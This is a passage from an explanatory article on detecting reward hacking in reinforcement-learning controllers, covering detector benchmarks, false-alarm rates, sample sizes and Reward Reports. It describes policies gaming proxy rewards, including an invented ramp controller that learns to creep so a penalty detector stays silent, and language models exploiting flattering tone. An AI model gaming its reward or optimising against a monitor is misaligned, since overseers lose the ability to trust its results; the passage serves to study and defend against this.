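A more basic problem is that two of the six detectors use the true reward. One flags an episode when the ratio of proxy to true reward moves away from its normal value, and the other when the correlation between the two rewards falls sharply. Removing either of these detectors cut the F-1 score from 0.80 to 0.76, while removing any of the other four left it at 0.79 or higher. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their framework requires a well-defined true objective.

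General-purpose anomaly detectors look for unusual sequences of behaviour. The best one tested caught 67.1% of the hacking episodes, and 72.4% of its alarms were correct. This is probably closer to what an operator could achieve without seeing the true reward, although the detector learned normal behaviour from episodes that experts had already cleared.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine equipment faults in a simulated spacecraft landing, including noisy sensors and a stuck engine control. No detector was best for every fault. The one with the highest average AUROC, 87.4%, flagged 37.8% of normal steps when its threshold was low enough to catch 95% of faulty ones. With a stricter threshold, its average delay before raising an alarm was 272 steps, where a delay of 334 steps meant no alarm was raised.

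*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six simulated tasks. Its new detector learns how the process normally responds to each action and raises an alarm when the response differs. The detector's AUROC was 95.8%. With its threshold set to catch 95% of faulty steps, it also flagged 12.8% of normal ones. At that rate, a detector monitoring an insulin pump that chooses 288 doses a day would raise about 37 false alarms on an ordinary day.

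In all these tests, the policy stayed fixed and the researchers damaged the sensors, the controls or the process. In reward hacking, the equipment works normally and the policy causes the harm. Braking on the ramp slows a car as it should, so a detector that checks whether the car responds normally would probably miss the problem.

Mittag and colleagues recognise that a controller can move into unfamiliar situations while every individual step stays predictable. They added a score for unusual combinations of state and action, but it made no discernible difference. However, their tests contained only equipment faults, so they don't show whether such a score would detect a controller that exploits its proxy reward.

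Their benchmark also showed that an alarm can look better than it is, because many detectors' scores drift upwards during a run even when nothing is wrong. One detector in the spacecraft test had an AUROC of 90.1% when its scores were compared with those from earlier steps of the same run, but 53.9% when they were compared with those from a fault-free run at the same moment. The second comparison requires repeating the run without the fault. The researchers could do this for the landing, but a road authority cannot replay a past day's traffic under the old signal plan.

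### What happens when training includes the detector

Pan and colleagues suggest adding a working detector's score to the reward as a penalty. They warn, however, that the controller will then optimise against the detector, so the detector has to remain accurate even as the controller learns to evade it.

In an invented example, merging earns a proxy reward of 20 with no penalty. Stopping on the ramp earns 22.9 with a penalty of 5, for a total of 17.9. Creeping along the ramp at walking pace earns 22 with a penalty of 1, because the trusted policy also slows down there, for a total of 21. Training would favour creeping, so the drivers on the ramp would still be stuck, but the alarm would no longer go off.

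*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar conflict in language models, where a policy can exploit a rare feature, such as a flattering tone, while its overall output hardly changes.

Keeping the detector's output out of the reward helps only if the operator also avoids retraining the controller repeatedly until one version raises no alarm. If every retrained controller is harmful and the detector has an independent 81.7% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one of five goes undetected is 64%.

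### How many measurements it takes to notice harm

An operator who can measure the true objective occasionally can compare the period before a new controller with the period after. How many measurements this takes depends on the size of the change relative to the ordinary variation between measurements. For a change of $d$ standard deviations, the number needed in each period is about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

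The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% chance of reporting a change when there was none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| Change in standard deviations | Measurements per period | Length of each period at one a week | At one a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 months | 16 days |
| 0.5 | 63 | 1.2 years | 2 months |
| 0.25 | 251 | 4.8 years | 8 months |
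| 0.1 | 1,570 | 30 years | 4.3 years |

Suppose the average journey time in a weekly survey has a standard deviation of two minutes, and a new controller adds half a minute to the average journey. Because the increase is only a quarter of a standard deviation, detecting it would take nearly five years of surveys with the controller and as many without it. At 50,000 trips a day, drivers would together lose more than 400 hours every day the controller ran. If a controller instead held cars on the ramp for ten minutes, the survey would reveal the delay almost at once, provided it included those cars.

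Deaths are even harder to use because each patient provides only a yes-or-no outcome. Detecting a rise in mortality from 24.9% to 27.5%, the difference in the NICE-SUGAR glucose trial, takes about 4,500 patients per group at the same significance and power. The trial had about 3,000 per group, and a trial of that size would miss a real difference this large more than a third of the time.

The table also assumes independent measurements, but successive weeks often resemble each other because of roadworks, holidays or weather. If the correlation between one week and the next is 0.5 and halves with each additional week, the operator needs roughly three times as many weeks.

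Detecting a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes 251 measurements per period, but if the operator already has long records from before the change, about 126 measurements of the new period are enough. If demand and weather explain three-quarters of the variance, adjusting for them halves the standard deviation and reduces the 251 measurements to 63 per period.

More measurements do not remove a difference that affects one whole period, such as the season in the Twin Cities ramp-meter shutdown. Only random switching between the controllers would remove it.

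### Why weaker controllers give little warning

Operators may not be able to predict a controller's failure by testing weaker controllers first. Suppose four networks of increasing size produce average journey times of 63, 62, 61 and 60 seconds. A straight line through these points predicts 59 seconds for the next size. If the next network instead blocks the ramp, as in the first invented example, the average is 76 seconds.

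Testing more small networks would make the forecast look more certain but no more accurate, because all of them merge. Extrapolating from the true reward therefore fails across the phase transitions in Pan and colleagues' experiments, even when the operator can measure that reward perfectly.

Extrapolating the proxy score of a suspected exploit may be more useful. An engineer could deliberately train controllers of several sizes to block the ramp and record each one's average speed. If that speed rises with controller size towards the speed achieved by merging, a switch to blocking is likely soon. This works only for exploits that somebody has thought of. For the rest, Pan and colleagues recommend better methods of interpreting networks, so researchers can spot a new behaviour before it dominates, but they did not test any.

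Sudden changes also leave little time to react during training. In Shihab and colleagues' study, hacking appeared suddenly in 24% of cases, over 10 to 20 episodes, while their detector took about 12 episodes on average to flag hacking of any kind. The early-stopping rule described earlier requires no forecast, but it requires a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

### Recording what a proxy assumes

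An operator can design more specific alarms after writing down the assumptions behind the proxy. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document that records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, what they expect from it and what evidence would challenge their assumptions. The designers update the document as they revise the system and learn how it behaves in use.

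Gilbert and colleagues argue that existing forms of documentation, such as Model Cards, which describe a trained model at one point in time, cannot capture effects that develop after deployment. One of their examples is Los Gatos, California, where navigation software recommended a short cut through suburban roads, which became congested once many drivers took it.

A report for the ramp controller might contain these entries.

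| Entry | Ramp controller (invented) |
|---|---|
| Reward | Average speed of all cars |
| Purpose | Short journeys |
| Assumption | When average speed rises, journeys get shorter, including for cars on the ramp |
| Evidence against it | Any car waits on the ramp for more than four minutes |
| Revision | Release cars before they have waited four minutes |

A cheap detector on the ramp could provide the alarm in the fourth entry without measuring journey times. The alarm would not detect a harm that nobody listed, such as extra traffic on local streets.

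It is unclear how widely operators use Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues maintain a public collection and invite contributions. Their paper includes examples for a Meta chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommendation service and Project Flow, the traffic simulator from Pan and colleagues' experiments. The traffic example is hypothetical. Gilbert and colleagues wrote all four as demonstrations, so they are evidence that such reports can be written, but not that one has helped an operator catch a failing proxy.

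The Interstate 24 team kept a similar record without using this format. They published the successive versions of their reward, along with the crashes, excessive gaps and other faults that led to each revision. They found most of those faults in simulation, where they could see the crashes and calculate every car's fuel use.
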